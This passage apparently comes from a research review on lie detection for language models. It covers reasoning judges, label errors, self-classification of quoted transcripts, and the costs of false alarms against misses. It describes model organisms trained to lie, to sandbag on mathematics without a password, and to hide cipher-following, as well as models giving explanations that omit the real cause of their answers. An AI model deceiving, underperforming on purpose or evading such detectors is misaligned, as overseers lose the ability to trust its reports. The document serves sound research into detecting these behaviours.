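### Whether written reasoning shows belief

The reasoning judge still had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained lies, partly because Cooney and colleagues had selected responses whose reasoning revealed the belief, and the judge read that reasoning.

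To show that a model is lying, researchers must already have some way to detect what it believes, so their test cases include only lies that at least one method can detect. Lies that leave no trace in the model's reasoning would be missing. Smith and colleagues add that if researchers label every response without a written admission as honest, they can't tell a detector of deception from one that detects only *verbalised* deception.

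In current models, a written statement such as "I do know the user is female" is often good evidence of belief. Smith and colleagues note that the most sophisticated deception yet found in language models relies on reasoning in words. If a model has to write out its reasoning to work out a plan, what it writes is probably related to that plan.

But a model can learn to write such sentences like any others. Cooney and colleagues trained their organisms on the reasoning as well as the answers, and they accept that the reasoning may not reflect the model's internal computation. The French translation is stronger evidence, because the belief affected a task that didn't mention it. The mathematics organisms reasoned about underperforming on 94 per cent of new mathematics questions, but this is weaker evidence because training had directly shaped that reasoning.

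Models can also leave the real cause of an answer out of their explanations. Hopkins and colleagues used examples to teach models that a star marks the correct option, then put the star beside a wrong one. Some models chose the starred option and justified it by the content of the question, without mentioning the star. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that a model may have no access to the cause of its choice, in which case it is inventing an explanation rather than concealing the real one. The models gave these explanations after answering, so the result doesn't show that reasoning written before an answer is equally unreliable.

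Written reasoning that expresses a belief is fairly good evidence that the model holds it, if the belief also affects what the model does elsewhere. The absence of such reasoning is much weaker evidence that the model lacks the belief, since a model may hold a belief it doesn't write down.

#### Errors in the labels

The simplest way to establish a belief is to ask the question neutrally, record the answer, and then ask again under pressure. Hopkins and colleagues did this with open-weight models in 12 settings. When another model reviewed the results with full information, about 25 per cent of the labels changed. In one setting, which tested whether a model judges an opinion differently when it appears to be the model's own, 46 per cent changed. When a model is uncertain, its answer may change at random, which looks the same as a change caused by pressure.

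Cooney and colleagues found similar problems in a public dataset in which models give wrong answers to dangerous questions. An automated check disagreed with the listed correct answer in 34 per cent of the samples labelled as lies and 13 per cent of those labelled as honest. If the listed answer is wrong, a reply labelled as a lie may be honest and correct.

Confessions are also unreliable evidence of a hidden goal, because some models confess to behaviours they do not have. Cooney and colleagues asked models that had not been trained to have the organisms' hidden behaviours whether they had them. For each of four behaviours, Llama 3.3 70B falsely said that it had the behaviour on 17.5 to 20 per cent of the questions, while the two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5 per cent.

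### Asking the model to check its own statement

Before concluding that a probe has found a hidden belief, a researcher should check whether the model will reveal the belief when asked in another way. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic tested this on Claude models in five settings (*Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, 2025). In one, they had trained a model to follow instructions written in a simple cipher and to deny that it could see any. In another, an ordinary Claude model gave wrong answers when the user seemed to intend harm.

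Researchers quoted each conversation back to the model that had produced it, in a new context, and asked it to score how likely the reply was to contain a false statement. The scores had an average AUROC of 0.82. Further training on honest answers to unrelated questions, together with a prompt that encouraged honesty, raised this to 0.88. Quoting the conversation worked better than asking the model a follow-up question in the original conversation.

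Wang and colleagues did not pursue truth probes, which did worse in their first tests. With a setup close to the original Apollo probe's, they got an AUROC of 0.696 on role-playing lies, compared with 0.964 in the original work on a different model. Their best version reached 0.816. They tested them in only some of their settings, and they caution that more development might have improved the probes.

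Later results also support quoting the conversation. Hopkins and colleagues found that models detected lies better when asked about "the AI" in a transcript than when asked about themselves. With simple prompts, Qwen3-235B had an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99. Training a smaller Gemma model to detect its own lies raised its AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie in its training, but the model reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on new kinds.

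If a model rejects its own statement when someone quotes it back, its two stated answers conflict, and the researcher can see this without a probe. The researcher still has to rule out the possibility that the model's belief changed with the context. If the model affirms the statement when it is quoted back and only the probe reading conflicts with it, the reading may reflect something deeper, or it may be wrong. The nine steps matter most in this second case.

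Self-classification also produces false alarms. Wang and colleagues trained one model to do badly at mathematics unless the prompt contained a password. They had the model write the user's next message after each of its solutions. The imagined user claimed there was a mistake in 77 per cent of the wrong solutions and 40 per cent of the correct ones.

### Weighing false alarms against missed cases

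Applying this many controls could remove real divergences along with spurious ones. A model may represent a fact with only moderate confidence and still misstate it, and step 4 would remove that case. If a model lies in answer to every question on one subject, the subject alone predicts the lie, and a text-only baseline trained on examples of those lies may do as well as the probe.

Suppose that 40 of the audit's original 180 disagreements were real, and that 14 of those are among the 20 left after the controls. The controls have raised the share of real cases from 22 to 70 per cent, but they have removed 26 of the 40 real cases.

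Whether this is a good trade depends on what follows from a flag. If p is the chance that a flagged case is real, acting on the flag is worthwhile when

p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If missing a real case is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is 0.1, and all 180 disagreements warrant further checking. The cut-off rises to 0.8 if a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss, and even the final 20 fall below it.

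Low-effort screening resembles the first situation. Most of the detectors that Wang and colleagues built flagged about 5 per cent of replies to ordinary questions, and some of those replies did contain mistakes. Wang and colleagues thought it plausible, though far from certain, that such detectors could help people search large collections of conversations. Such screening doesn't need most of the nine steps, because someone will read the flagged replies before drawing any conclusion.

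A published claim that a model hides its beliefs is closer to the second situation. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a *weak hope*, that lie detectors will be one useful auditing tool among several, from a *strong hope*, that they will support claims about a model's beliefs with, say, 95 per cent confidence. They consider the weak hope plausible and the strong hope far beyond current methods. A divergence claim about particular answers needs something like the strong hope to be true.

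Researchers can also measure how many real cases their controls remove by running the whole procedure on models whose beliefs they have verified. If the procedure detects only 35 of 100 known lies, finding none in a new model is weak evidence that the model is honest. Counting the lies lost at each step would show which controls are too strict and how many lies the probe missed before any control was applied. The results on trained model organisms suggest that the probe could miss many.
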